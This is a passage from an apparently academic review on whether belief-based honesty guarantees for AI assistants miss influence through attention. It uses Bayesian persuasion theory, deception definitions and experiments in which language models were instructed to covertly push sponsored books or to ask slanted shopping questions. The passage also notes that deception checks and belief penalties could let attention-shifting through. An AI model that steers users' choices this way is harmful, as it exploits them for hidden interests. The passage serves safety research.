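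In *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, Persson (2013) argues that more competition can leave a buyer knowing less. When it becomes easy to ask for her attention, sellers with worse offers join in, and at some point she stops screening offers and picks some at random to examine. A single seller can also exploit her limited attention. If she is already inclined to buy, he gains nothing from her learning more, so he can distract her with another topic that interests her. If the law makes him disclose an unfavorable fact, he can hide it among irrelevant ones. He can also split the product's costs and benefits into so many components that she can't examine enough of them to change her mind. Persson concludes that disclosure rules may have to specify how a seller presents information as well as what he discloses.

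Briefly directing someone's attention can also have lasting effects. Gossner and colleagues studied a person learning about several goods whose values are independent of one another. Under some assumptions, directing her attention to one good a single time persistently raises the total attention she gives that good and lowers the total she gives every other. *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis, 2021) extends this result to cases where learning about one thing also gives information about another. The result holds for a wide range of such connections when there are two sources of information. With more than two, it holds if the sources are substitutes, meaning that learning from one makes the others less useful, but not in general.

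The people in these models process information correctly once they have it, so the models show that Bayesian updating offers limited protection against someone who controls what is easy to learn. The models also treat the influence on attention as separate from the content of a message. In Liang and colleagues' work, the initial influence comes from outside the model.

### When salience changes the belief

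Another defence is that salience does affect people, but by changing their beliefs. Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025) provide good evidence of this in *How People Use Statistics*. They paid participants a bonus for answering probability questions to within five percentage points. One question tested the gambler's fallacy with 100 sequences of two fair coin flips, each either tail-head or head-head. On average, participants estimated that 47 percent were head-head, when the correct answer was 50. When the sequences were six flips long, and each was either a particular mix of heads and tails or six heads, the average estimate for six heads fell to 35 percent. The share of participants who gave exactly the right answer fell from 55 to 41 percent.

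The researchers attribute the mistake to people attending to the proportion of heads. When the researchers described the same sequences by the individual flips that differed between them, fewer people made the mistake, and fewer said they had attended to that proportion.

Another of their experiments put identical numbers into two stories. In one, a computer picks urn A with probability 25 percent and urn B otherwise, then draws a ball. Urn A is 80 percent green and urn B 20 percent green, and the ball is green. In the other, 25 percent of a city's taxis are green and the rest are blue. A witness who identifies either colour correctly 80 percent of the time says that the taxi in an accident was green. The probability that the ball came from urn A, or that the taxi really was green, is

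(0.25 × 0.8) ÷ (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.57

Few people gave this answer. In the urn story, many answered 25, 50 or 80 percent. In the taxi story, far more answered about 80 percent, apparently because the witness's report drew their attention away from how rare green taxis were.

These experiments weaken the assumption that changing what is salient leaves beliefs unchanged, but they don't support a Bayesian explanation. The taxi story adds no evidence to what the urn story provides, so a Bayesian would give the same answer to both. To explain the difference in people's answers through the cost of information, an economist would have to suppose that a percentage is harder to use when it describes taxis than when it describes urns.

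Even if attention affects some choices through mistaken beliefs, it may affect others directly. Someone can misjudge the chance that a taxi was green and, on another occasion, give too little weight to a cost that she judges correctly. Conlon's messages also worked on participants who knew all the values.

A broader version of the defence concerns beliefs about the options as a whole. The buyer who underweights upkeep knows what M costs to maintain, but she may also believe that M is the better buy. If researchers count that conclusion as a belief, nearly any change in a deliberate choice involves a change of belief. It is sometimes useful to ask people about such conclusions, as when students in Chetty and colleagues' study misjudged the total on a bill. But knowing that the buyer's conclusion changed doesn't explain why it changed. The explanation is still that the display drew her attention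 away from upkeep.

### Knowing a fact and using it

The last defence of the Bayesian model is that someone who neglects a fact doesn't believe it while she is choosing. She may know it well enough to answer a question about it, but it isn't among the beliefs that guide her decision.

The philosophers Elga and Rayo (2019) give a precise theory of this in *Fragmentation and information access*. They compare memory to a telephone book. A book sorted by name and a book sorted by number contain the same entries, but only the second lets a reader quickly find out whose number is 545-3899. People have the same difficulty. For example, Jack has a neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he answers at once that she lives in 23-H, but if someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't remember.

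Elga and Rayo argue that no simple list of Jack's beliefs can describe him. A list that includes the fact that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H predicts that he can answer both questions, and a list without it predicts that he can answer neither. They replace the list with an access table, which gives the information available to a person in each kind of situation. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) gives each row of the table its own set of probabilities, and a rational person maximises expected value using the probabilities in the row for her situation. Their example is someone trying to think of an English word that ends in MT. She knows how to spell "dreamt", but she can use that knowledge to solve the puzzle only once the word has become salient.

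A table for the laptop buyer would have one row for when a friend asks about upkeep and another for when she is looking at the window display. In the first row, M costs $150 to maintain and O costs $20. In the second, she acts as if the figures were $75 and $10, so buying M maximises her expected value. The display changed her choice by moving her from the first row to the second, and she is fully Bayesian within each row.

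This description is coherent, but it doesn't remove attention from the explanation, because something still has to determine which row she is in. Elga and Rayo make a similar point about the suggestion that a memory becomes a belief only when someone recalls it. Anyone who says this must also say which memories a person recalls in which situations, which is the information the access table contains. They also note that each row could have its own values as well as its own probabilities. The theory therefore also allows a description of the buyer in which her probabilities are the same in both rows and only the value she puts on upkeep differs.

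It also fits some kinds of neglect better than others. Someone who has completely forgotten about upkeep is like Jack at the door of 23-H. But a person can have a fact in mind and still give it too little weight. The philosopher Schwarz raises a related difficulty using chess. A weak player may consider the rules and the position of every piece and still choose a bad move. It seems false to say he didn't know the rules or the position when he chose. In Conlon's experiment, the coins were on the screen while people underweighted them, and in the Allais gambles people can read every probability as they decide. The claim that such a person temporarily believes a different number conflicts with what she would say if asked at that moment.

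As a rough guide, Elga and Rayo suggest attributing a belief to someone when her access table predicts enough of the behaviour that normally goes with it, so she can believe something she isn't currently using. The laptop buyer would probably pass this test, because she would tell a friend that M costs $150 to maintain and would set aside the money, even though she gave the cost too little weight in the shop.

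Whether the buyer's belief changed therefore depends on what researchers mean by belief and how they measure it.

| What "belief" means | Does the display change the laptop buyer's belief? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The upkeep figures she gives when asked | No | The effect on her choice is separate from any effect on her beliefs |
| Her overall judgement of which laptop is better | Probably | A survey could detect the effect, but would still have to explain it |
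| The figures she acts on while choosing | Yes | A Bayesian model can describe the effect, with the display determining which figures she uses |
| What she is disposed to say and do across many situations | Mostly not | One distorted purchase doesn't show that she has stopped believing the true figures |

The third reading preserves the Bayesian model and resembles the behavioural test in Ward and colleagues' definition of deception. But it requires researchers to infer the belief from the choice, so they can't tell whether someone has the upkeep figure wrong or is neglecting it.

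## Would a guarantee stated over beliefs let this influence through?

A limit on how far the shop could move the laptop buyer's beliefs would not have helped her, because she bought the wrong machine even though she could state every upkeep figure correctly. A developer who wants to show that an AI assistant doesn't mislead people still has a good reason to set limits on beliefs. A belief about a laptop's upkeep is right or wrong whatever the buyer wants, so the developer can check it without knowing whether she prefers a good-looking machine to a cheap one.

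### The guarantee and a counterexample

Write m for anything the assistant may output, pₘ for the person's posterior after she has seen it, and qₘ for a reference posterior. A belief guarantee then states that

D(pₘ, qₘ) ≤ ε for every permitted output m

where D measures the distance between two sets of probabilities and ε is the tolerance. One common choice for D is total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two posteriors give to any event. If ε is 0.05 and the reference probability that a laptop will last five years is 60 percent, the assistant must leave her somewhere between 55 and 65 percent.

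How strict the guarantee is depends heavily on the reference. If the reference is what she believed before the conversation, the assistant can't tell her anything surprising, however true. If it is what she would believe after reading the same facts in a neutral layout, the assistant can inform her but can't slant the facts. If it is the truth, the assistant must also correct the mistakes she arrived with. A developer could also compare each belief with the one she held just before the latest message, but then small steps would add up. With ε at 0.01, 20 messages could move her by 20 percentage points.

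The argument against relying on a guarantee stated over beliefs is that it limits only a person's beliefs, while her choice also depends on how much weight she gives to facts she already knows. An assistant's outputs can change those weights, so even a guarantee with ε at zero doesn't limit how far the outputs can move her choice.

The laptop example proves the last step. The buyer knows all the figures, so her prior, the neutral reference and the truth are the same. Neither a plain table of figures nor a window display featuring M's design changes her posterior, so both satisfy the guarantee with ε at zero. But she buys O after reading the table and M after seeing the display. Since her posterior is the same in both cases, a rule based only on posteriors cannot permit one output and forbid the other.

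Her loss in that example is $30, but the guarantee doesn't keep it that small. M leads by $100 before upkeep. If its extra upkeep could be any amount, then at an attention weight of 0.5 she buys M whenever the extra upkeep is below $200, and can lose almost $100. At a weight of 0.1 she can lose almost $900, and at a weight of zero her loss has no limit.

This argument shows what the guarantee would allow, but it doesn't establish what an assistant could achieve. Its first premise is empirical, and the best evidence for it is Conlon's experiment with coins, in which messages changed how people weighed amounts they already knew. If assistants could shift attention only slightly, a guarantee about beliefs might protect people well enough in practice.

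### When limiting beliefs is enough

The guarantee protects a Bayesian buyer who maximises expected value. Suppose all possible outcomes have values within a range of R dollars, and her posterior is within ε of the reference posterior in total variation. The two posteriors can then disagree about any option's expected value by at most εR. She may overrate the option she picks by εR and underrate the one she rejects by εR, so she loses at most 2εR in expected value, judged by the reference posterior. If R is $200 and ε is 0.05, she loses at most $20, and if ε is zero, she loses nothing.

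Economists study this kind of person in the theory of Bayesian persuasion, which began with Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). A sender and a receiver start with the same prior. The sender commits to a policy for what he will reveal in each state of the world. The receiver knows the policy, sees his signal, updates her beliefs and takes the action that is best for her. Kamenica and Gentzkow worked out when the sender can gain from such a policy, even though the receiver understands what he is doing.

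Suppose an assistant earns a commission on second-hand laptops. A buyer thinks that 30 in 100 are reliable, and she buys one only if it is at least 50 percent likely to be reliable. Without advice she never buys. The assistant's best policy is to recommend all 30 reliable laptops and 30 of the 70 unreliable ones. Half of the recommended laptops are then reliable, which is just enough for her to buy, so the assistant makes 60 sales instead of none. Measured by the number of correct decisions, she is no worse off, because she rightly buys 30 laptops and rightly rejects 40, for the same total of 70 as if she had rejected all 100.

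The assistant gains only by moving her posterior to 50 percent. If a guarantee keeps every posterior within 10 percentage points of her 30 percent prior, her posterior never exceeds 40 percent, so she never buys and the assistant gains nothing. If the guarantee allows 20 points, the assistant can still raise her posterior to 50 percent, but it can't lower it below 10 percent when it withholds a recommendation. Her posteriors must average out to her prior, so the assistant can make at most 50 sales.

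*Bayesian Persuasion under Ex Ante and Ex Post Constraints* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and Zabarnyi, 2021) studies limits of this kind in general. An ex post constraint keeps some function of the posterior below a threshold after every signal, as the belief guarantee does. An ex ante constraint limits only the function's average across signals. If the laptop buyer's belief may move by 10 points on average, the assistant can still make 25 sales by influencing her on only a quarter of the laptops, whereas a limit of 10 points on every output prevents all 25.

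Babichenko and colleagues had uses outside AI safety in mind. An advertising platform, for example, might limit how much an advertiser can learn about a web user, to protect the user's privacy. They also propose limiting the information in each signal to suit a receiver with a short attention span, such as a busy executive. This restricts how much the sender tells her, though, and they note that the receiver in their model always pays full attention to what she gets.

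Two recent papers apply Bayesian persuasion to AI. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) considers a person who has to answer n yes-or-no questions and an AI system that has the answers but whose goal is to get her to say yes as often as possible. If she would get R₀ answers right on average without help, she gets at most (n + R₀)/2 right on average when the system pursues its goal optimally. For example, if she would average seven out of ten on her own, she averages at most 8.5 with the system. If the answers are statistically independent, she gains nothing.

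These are limits on how much a misaligned system can help her. The reassurance that she won't do worse than she would on her own depends on her responding optimally to whatever she learns. The laptop buyer doesn't respond optimally, so the display can leave her worse off.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove a more hopeful result about several misaligned assistants. They imagine a doctor whose assistants each favour one manufacturer's drugs. If some weighted average of the assistants' goals comes close to the doctor's own, competition between the assistants lets her do about as well, under further conditions, as she would with a perfectly aligned assistant. The guarantee is about how well she does, not about her beliefs, but the proof still relies on her posterior beliefs.

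Collina and colleagues also cover a doctor with bounded rationality, who makes random mistakes but still picks better options more often. Her mistakes become rarer as the gap between two options widens. If the laptop buyer made such mistakes, she might occasionally choose M, but never more often than O, because O is worth $30 more to her. A display that halves her attention to upkeep puts M ahead by $35, so she would then usually choose M, even with random mistakes.

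This omission goes back to the field's starting assumptions. In a review, Kamenica (2019) writes that most economists implicitly take behaviour to depend on preferences, technology and information. This list does not include attention, and he defines persuasion as influence through information.

### What counts as deception or manipulation

Most definitions of AI deception also focus on belief. The survey *AI Deception* defines a signal as deceptive if three conditions hold: the receiver's action benefits or could benefit the sender, the action is a rational response to the receiver's belief, and that belief differs from the sender's own. The window display fails the third condition because the buyer and the shop agree about the upkeep figures. It arguably fails the second too, since buying M is a poor response to what the buyer believes, although the survey allows for models of limited rationality.

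A newer paper, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), criticises an influential definition of deception as systematically inducing false beliefs, but for a different reason. A language model may repeat a misconception because it was common in the training text, so the definition is useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model gave a misleading answer. This criticism is about what happens inside the model, and it keeps false belief as the effect on the person.

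Ward and colleagues' definition looks more promising, because it doesn't depend on what people say they believe. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) states it for structural causal games, which are diagrams of how players' decisions affect one another and what each player observes before deciding. A player believes a proposition if she acts as though she had observed it to be true and would have acted differently if she had observed it to be false. One player deceives another if he intentionally causes her decision and she believes something false that he doesn't believe.

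In their example, a defender is strong nine times out of ten, and an attacker wants to attack only a weak one. The attacker can't see the defender's strength, only whether he retreats. A weak defender therefore stands his ground, and the attacker holds back. She would also have held back if she had seen that he was strong, but would have attacked if she had seen that he was weak. By this test, she falsely believes he is strong.

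For the laptop buyer, the important proposition is that M's upkeep is below $120, which would make M the better buy. This is false, since the real figure is $150. She meets the first half of the test because she buys M, as she would if she had seen a figure of $100. The second half depends on what counts as observing the real figure. If reading it in the small print is enough, she has already observed it and still buys M, so she doesn't count as believing the falsehood. If observing it means hearing it from a friend at the till, she would switch to O, so she does count as believing it.

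The first reading fits the formal account better, because a player in these games observes whatever information is available to her when she decides. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* points out that, under this account, an agent can't have a false belief about something it directly observes, and nobody can tell from an agent's behaviour what it believes about a proposition if its behaviour doesn't respond to that proposition. Someone who knows a cost and ignores it completely therefore has no identifiable belief about it, so whoever got her to ignore it has not deceived her about it.

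A definition of manipulation can cover such cases more easily. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) gives an early one. It counts a system's communication as manipulative if a person responds in a way that benefits the system, and does so because the communication bypassed her rational deliberation, gave her a faulty mental state or put her under pressure. The benefit can be, for example, a higher reward in training, and the system need not intend anything. If an assistant earned a reward for selling M and played down upkeep, its communication would probably meet this definition.

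Kenton and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what counts as bypassing deliberation. They also worry that their definition is too broad, since it could include graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, or a joke that works by briefly misleading the listener. They accept this because they would rather know about such behaviour even when it does people good.

More recent definitions are also broad but set different limits on what counts as manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines manipulation as influencing a decision by deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. It treats deception as a special case, so an assistant could manipulate someone by exploiting her mental shortcuts without saying anything false. But it distinguishes manipulation from nudging, which changes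 how a choice is arranged, so it is unclear whether reordering a list of laptops would count as manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influence without a person's full awareness or understanding, and adds that researchers disagree about how to separate it from legitimate influence.

Work on how people deceive one another also suggests that false belief is only part of the problem. *Inside Deception* (Masters, Sarkadi and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 factors that help deceive people. Ten of them, such as urgency and scarcity, trigger hasty, poorly considered action. Of the rest, six appear mainly to create false beliefs and five to conceal the truth. The classification doesn't measure how much each factor matters, but it does mean that a system trained only to avoid creating false beliefs could still use many of the known techniques.

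### Proposals that rely on beliefs

The clearest recent proposal to judge AI systems by their effect on beliefs comes from Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

(distance from the truth after the dialogue − distance from the truth before it) ÷ number of the speaker's messages

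Each distance is the sum, over a list of facts, of the gap between the listener's probability for that fact and its truth value, 0 or 1. Suppose a house has no garage and a buyer is initially 50 percent sure it has one. If a single message from the seller raises this to 90 percent, the misalignment is 0.4. If the seller admits there is no garage and the buyer believes him, it is −0.5. The honest seller would score worse under an older measure, which counts any change in belief as deceptive.

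Abdulhai and colleagues tested the measure on dialogues between language models, using another model to estimate the listener's beliefs. Its correlation with 20 human annotators' ratings of 60 dialogues was 0.79, the highest of the five measures the researchers tried. They then used it as a penalty when training a model to persuade buyers to view a house. Misalignment was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for a standard version of the model, but task success was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53.

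The laptop display would score zero on this measure, because the buyer's beliefs are accurate before and after it. If developers reward a model for sales and penalise it only for misleading beliefs, the model could earn the reward without the penalty by drawing attention away from a known drawback. Training might therefore push a model towards this kind of influence. The experiments don't show whether this happened, because they didn't measure human attention and their listeners were language models, which the theory treats as choosing according to their estimated beliefs.

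*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) calls for safety work to audit how AI dialogue affects beliefs instead of only detecting manipulative tactics. In its dataset of 1,035 interactions between people and AI systems, existing methods could identify manipulative tactics, but what they found did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved. This supports looking beyond tactics, but an audit that measures only beliefs could still miss a system's influence on choices, just as one that counts only tactics may miss its influence on beliefs.

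Sahbane and colleagues compared two ways of preventing deception in simple games. The first removes, during training, the link between the system's action and the other player's decision, so the system has no incentive to influence her by any means, including her attention. But in a game where the system could earn points only by telling her the value of a hidden number, it learned nothing useful. The second method checks each candidate policy in every possible situation and rejects any that deceive. With this check, the system learned to report the number honestly. The check is exact in games small enough to examine completely, but it detects only false beliefs, so it could let through a policy that influences her by shifting her attention.

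Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, define AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards a hidden objective, but their main measure covers only beliefs. In a study with 488 participants, they tested an interface that warns people about manipulative tactics while they chat. Beliefs shifted 78 percent less towards the system's objective, which is evidence that the warnings protect beliefs. But this measure could miss a decision that changed while beliefs stayed the same.

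The table compares what these works would register if an assistant, instead of a shop window, drew the buyer's attention to M's design.

| Work | What it limits or measures | Would it register the influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Babichenko and colleagues | How far each posterior may move | No |
| Yachbes and Tardos; Collina and colleagues | How well someone does who decides from her posterior | No, because their models leave out attention |
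| Abdulhai and colleagues | Distance between beliefs and true facts | No |
| *The Hidden Puppet Master*; Smith and colleagues | Shifts in belief | Only if the belief is about which laptop to buy |
| Sahbane and colleagues, deception check | False beliefs inferred from actions | Only if observing the figure means giving it full weight |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Reported beliefs and actions | Yes, if it changed what people did |

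None of these works proves that a deployed assistant keeps real people's beliefs within ε of a reference. Babichenko and colleagues' constraints have the right mathematical form, but they are conditions in a model of a Bayesian receiver. Only Abdulhai and colleagues, with a training penalty, and *The Hidden Puppet Master*, with an audit, propose to judge AI influence by beliefs alone. The counterexample is therefore mainly a warning about guarantees that developers might build from such proposals.

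### Asking people, or watching what they choose

Neither of the two obvious ways to measure beliefs gives a belief guarantee that covers attention. This is a difficulty for a developer, who could otherwise reply that the guarantee works if testers measure beliefs properly.

If a tester asks the buyer about upkeep, she gives the right figures and he misses the influence. Paying her for accurate answers wouldn't help, since they already are accurate. If he infers her belief from her purchase instead, he detects the influence. A fully attentive buyer would choose M only if she thought its extra upkeep was less than $100. It is really $130, so he concludes that the display misled her. But his only evidence is that she bought M. To keep her inferred belief on the correct side of $100, the assistant has to keep her buying O, so a guarantee about beliefs inferred this way is in effect a guarantee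 about her choice.

The tester could instead infer the belief from another choice, such as how much she would pay for a plan that covers M's upkeep. But the plan draws her attention to upkeep, so she would probably value it correctly, and the tester would miss the influence again. Whether he detects the influence therefore depends on whether he infers her belief from the choice he wants to protect.

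The tester might also ask her how likely she thinks it is that M is the better laptop for her. If her answer matches the choice she would make, it would reveal the influence without the tester having to watch what she buys. But the question may remind her of upkeep, and then her answer would no longer reflect what she was about to do. To judge her answer, the tester also needs to know which laptop is better for her, and that depends on how much she values design. The developer therefore loses the main advantage of a belief guarantee, which is that facts about upkeep don't depend on her tastes.

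A choice guarantee can still be a good idea, but a developer who offers one has to say what the person would have chosen without the influence, and why that choice is the right standard.

Testers can record beliefs and choices separately. Akbulut and colleagues point out that earlier experiments on how well AI systems influence people measured only changes in belief. They asked 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India to rate their views from 0 to 100 before and after learning about a topic, either by talking to a model or by reading cards. Participants then decided whether to commit to an action in principle and whether to commit money. If a conversation changes such decisions but not people's answers to factual questions about the options, a guarantee stated over beliefs would miss the effect. Reminding people of a fact they may have neglected could then help show whether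 the conversation changed their attention or their preferences.

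## Have AI interfaces and assistants been shown to steer choices this way?

An assistant that helps someone buy a laptop can influence her in several ways without saying anything false. It names two or three machines out of hundreds and puts one first. It may describe one machine's design at length and leave out the upkeep of all of them. It may ask whether she cares more about weight or screen size, and never ask about running costs. Each of these could shift her attention. Several could also change her beliefs, because she may not have known a laptop existed until the assistant named it, and she may take being listed first as a sign of quality.

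Online shops and search pages control some of the same things, but an assistant usually shows fewer options and can write a new description of each one to suit what the person has just said she wants.

### Sponsored books

Two preregistered experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* tested how far AI assistants can steer choices. In January and February 2026, 2,012 American eBook readers each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, averaging $7.40, and expected to receive the one they picked. The software selected a fifth of the titles at random to be sponsored, so sponsored books were no better than the others on average.

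One group used a search page that showed ten results at a time, with two sponsored books at the top. Each person in the other four groups talked to one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The model showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first. In the chat placement group, the model was instructed to ignore sponsorship, and each book kept its ordinary description. In the persuasion group, the model was instructed to push people strongly towards sponsored books without revealing this. The labelled group got the same persuasion, plus a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on the promoted books. In the concealed group, the model was instructed to persuade people without their noticing.

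| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book instead of $1 | Change after debriefing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 |
| Persuasion, labelled | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 |
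| Persuasion, concealed | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 percent of the time. The chat placement group picked one significantly more often, by about 7 points, while the search group's rate did not differ significantly from 20 percent. However, the 4.4-point difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance (adjusted p = 0.59). Its margin of error runs from −3.9 to 12.7 points, so the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate advantage for chat.

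In these experiments, chat placement comes closest to testing attention alone, because the model described sponsored and other books in the same way and only their position differed. But participants could reasonably have believed that the first book was the best match for their request, so placement may have changed their beliefs as well as their attention.

Telling the model to persuade had a much larger effect. About 34 more participants in every 100 chose a sponsored book than with chat placement, and the five models did not differ significantly. The warning and labels lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points. That drop could be due to chance, but the margin of error allows for a reduction of up to 15 points. The labelled and concealed groups took part about two weeks after the others, so random assignment doesn't fully protect comparisons between the earlier and later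 groups.

When the researchers asked participants after the task whether the recommendations had been biased, and towards which books, most had noticed no bias. In the persuasion group, fewer than a quarter noticed one, but those who did were usually right about which books the model was promoting. The researchers measured detection accuracy as the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias. In the labelled group, accuracy was only 35.1 percent, even though the labels were on the screen. The researchers suspect that participants saw the labels without connecting them to the assistant's arguments. Some may also not have regarded an openly labelled advertisement as bias.

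Participants could then exchange their book for $1. The groups did not differ significantly in how many kept the book, and the researchers conclude that persuasion produced genuine conviction. This is weak evidence, because participants were choosing between their book and a dollar, not between their book and the one they would otherwise have picked. If the assistant had steered someone to her second favourite, she might still prefer it to a dollar. Most people in every group took the dollar, so many of them probably didn't care much which book they got. Such people should be easy to influence, and the effect could be smaller for a more important purchase.

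Finally, the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the exchange again. In the persuasion group, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book now took the dollar, while 5 people switched the other way. In the search group, the numbers were 10 and 5. The researchers attribute the drop to resentment at having been manipulated. Another possibility is that some participants had believed the assistant was recommending the book on its merits, and valued it less once they knew otherwise.

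### What the assistants said

These results don't show how much of the persuasion worked through attention. The survey after the task asked participants how well the book suited them and how likely they were to read it, but not what they believed about any book's content, ratings or reputation. The researchers had also asked them not to look the books up online, so much of what they knew about the books came from the assistant. The study therefore doesn't separate attention from belief, which Conlon did by using invented goods.

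The transcripts suggest that beliefs changed too. The researchers identified eleven strategies and measured how much more often the models used each one for sponsored books than for other books. The table gives the main differences in the persuasion group and what each strategy could plausibly change.

| Strategy | Difference for sponsored books (points) | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional language | +96 | Attention to the book's appeal, or beliefs about its quality |
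| Links to the reader's stated tastes | +65 | Attention to those tastes, or a belief that the book fits them |
| Plausible claims that the catalogue doesn't support | +43 | Beliefs about how critics or readers received the book |
| Popularity as a reason to read it | +33 | Beliefs about its quality |
| Demonstrably false claims | +3 | Beliefs |
| Caveats and warnings | −55 | Beliefs about drawbacks, or attention to known ones |
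| Flat, minimal descriptions | −42 | Attention, or whether the reader learned of the book's merits at all |

Readers chose sponsored books more often in conversations where the model treated the alternatives worse. Caveats about other books were most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored one, followed by flat descriptions of other books and then links to the reader's tastes. Praise had no significant association, probably because almost every conversation contained it. The concealed models, which were told to keep descriptions similar in length, used flat descriptions much less, and the gap fell from 42 points to 8.

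Of the strategies, flat descriptions most resemble the small print in the laptop example. In the researchers' statistical model, a conversation in which only the unsponsored books got flat descriptions was 18.9 points more likely to end in a sponsored choice than one that treated all books alike. Multiplying this by the average gap of 42 points gives about 8 points, less than a quarter of the difference between persuasion and chat placement. This figure is rough because the models chose their strategies in response to each conversation, and easily influenced readers may have prompted different ones. A flat description also withholds information from someone who doesn't know the book.

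Sales screens could strongly influence choices long before AI. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered Americans a data protection plan through screens with dark patterns, which are designs that push people towards a particular choice. Mild versions more than doubled the share of people who accepted, and aggressive versions nearly quadrupled it. Hidden information and trick questions were among the most effective techniques. Both can leave people mistaken about what they are agreeing to, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of attention either.

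### Asking about one thing and not another

An assistant can also influence a purchase through its questions. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) simulated an assistant that asks a shopper one question and passes the answer to a separate recommender, which isn't told which product is sponsored.

In one example, a shopper is choosing between two pairs of headphones, each scored out of 10 on three features. Pair A scores 9 on the first feature, 4 on comfort and 6 on battery life. Pair B scores 4, 10 and 6, and costs slightly more. B is sponsored, and the assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more. The shopper gives 68 percent of her weight to the first feature, 22 percent to comfort and 10 percent to battery life, so she truthfully answers "comfort". The recommender then picks B, although A is worth 0.760 to her on Li's scale and B only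 0.525.

Another shopper puts 68 percent of her weight on comfort and 22 percent on the first feature. She gives the same answer and gets the same recommendation, but for her B is better, at 0.801 compared with 0.530. Nobody can tell from the conversation alone which of the two shoppers got good advice.

Li ran 40 simulated cases with no human shoppers. With a neutral question, the recommender picked the sponsored product in 40 percent of cases. The share stayed at 40 percent when the assistant was told that the platform benefited from one product but was instructed to remain helpful. It rose to 70 percent when the assistant was explicitly instructed to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's. Those instructions left the shopper worse off than the neutral question did in 12 cases and better off in none.

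The mild instruction probably had no effect because in 39 of the 40 cases the assistant still asked about both features that distinguished the products. This is weak evidence that a commercial interest alone doesn't make a model ask slanted questions, since all the cases used the same simple template with two products and three features.

An AI judge reviewed 20 of the conversations with slanted questions. It found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, including five that left her clearly worse off. It also marked all 20 conversations as failing to cover the important trade-off. An audit could therefore catch this influence by examining the questions as well as comparing the final advice with what the shopper said, but could miss it by doing only the latter.

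In Li's simulation, the question distorts what the recommender learns about the shopper but doesn't change her attention. Her preferences are fixed numbers, and she doesn't make the final choice. A real person might also give comfort more weight after being asked about it, much as Conlon's participants gave more weight to whatever the message described, but the simulation can't test this.

### Beliefs and choices measured together

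An experiment on attention should ideally record people's beliefs as well as their choices. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) came closer to this in two studies with 529 participants, one on instant coffee and one on hotels in Vienna. Participants first stated and ranked their preferences. A recommender then showed them four matching options, two of which had a recorded environmental feature such as recyclable packaging or a Green Key certificate.

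A language model wrote a two-sentence explanation for each option. In one group, the explanations covered only the participant's own preferences. In the other three groups, they also mentioned the environmental feature of the two greener options, which carried a badge too. One version only stated the feature, another described its benefits, and a third cited other customers who had chosen the product because of it. After choosing, participants rated the sustainability impact on a seven-point scale.

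| Explanation | Chose a greener option | Rated sustainability impact |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 51% | 4.01 |
| Feature stated plainly | 54% | 5.21 |
| Benefits of the feature | 69% | 5.68 |
| What other customers chose | 67% | 5.34 |

Stating the feature plainly raised the average rating by 1.2 points but had no significant effect on choices. The explanations about other customers produced almost the same rating as the plain ones, yet 13 percentage points more people chose a greener option. Halimeh and colleagues suggest that the more effective explanations changed how people reached a decision rather than what they believed.

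The wording could also have changed beliefs that the rating didn't capture. In the explanation of benefits, participants read that a certified hotel reduces environmental harm, which someone who had never heard of Green Key might not have known. In the explanation about other customers, they read that similar people had chosen the option, which would be new information if true. The researchers checked that the explanations described the environmental features accurately, but this check did not cover the claims about other customers. The rating also measured a general impression rather than the probability of a specific fact. Participants gave it after choosing, so the choice itself may have influenced it.

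The plain explanation is a useful test of prominence because it mentioned the environmental feature in the text and added a badge. Participants who saw it noticed the sustainability content about as much as those who saw the other two versions. Their choices still barely changed, so people can evidently notice a feature without giving it weight.

The options were close substitutes. Everyone saw products that matched their stated preferences, and without any environmental information people chose the greener ones about half the time. The choices were also hypothetical. Both factors probably made it easier for a few words to change people's choices, so the effect on actual bookings could be smaller.

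### When an accurate shortlist still misleads

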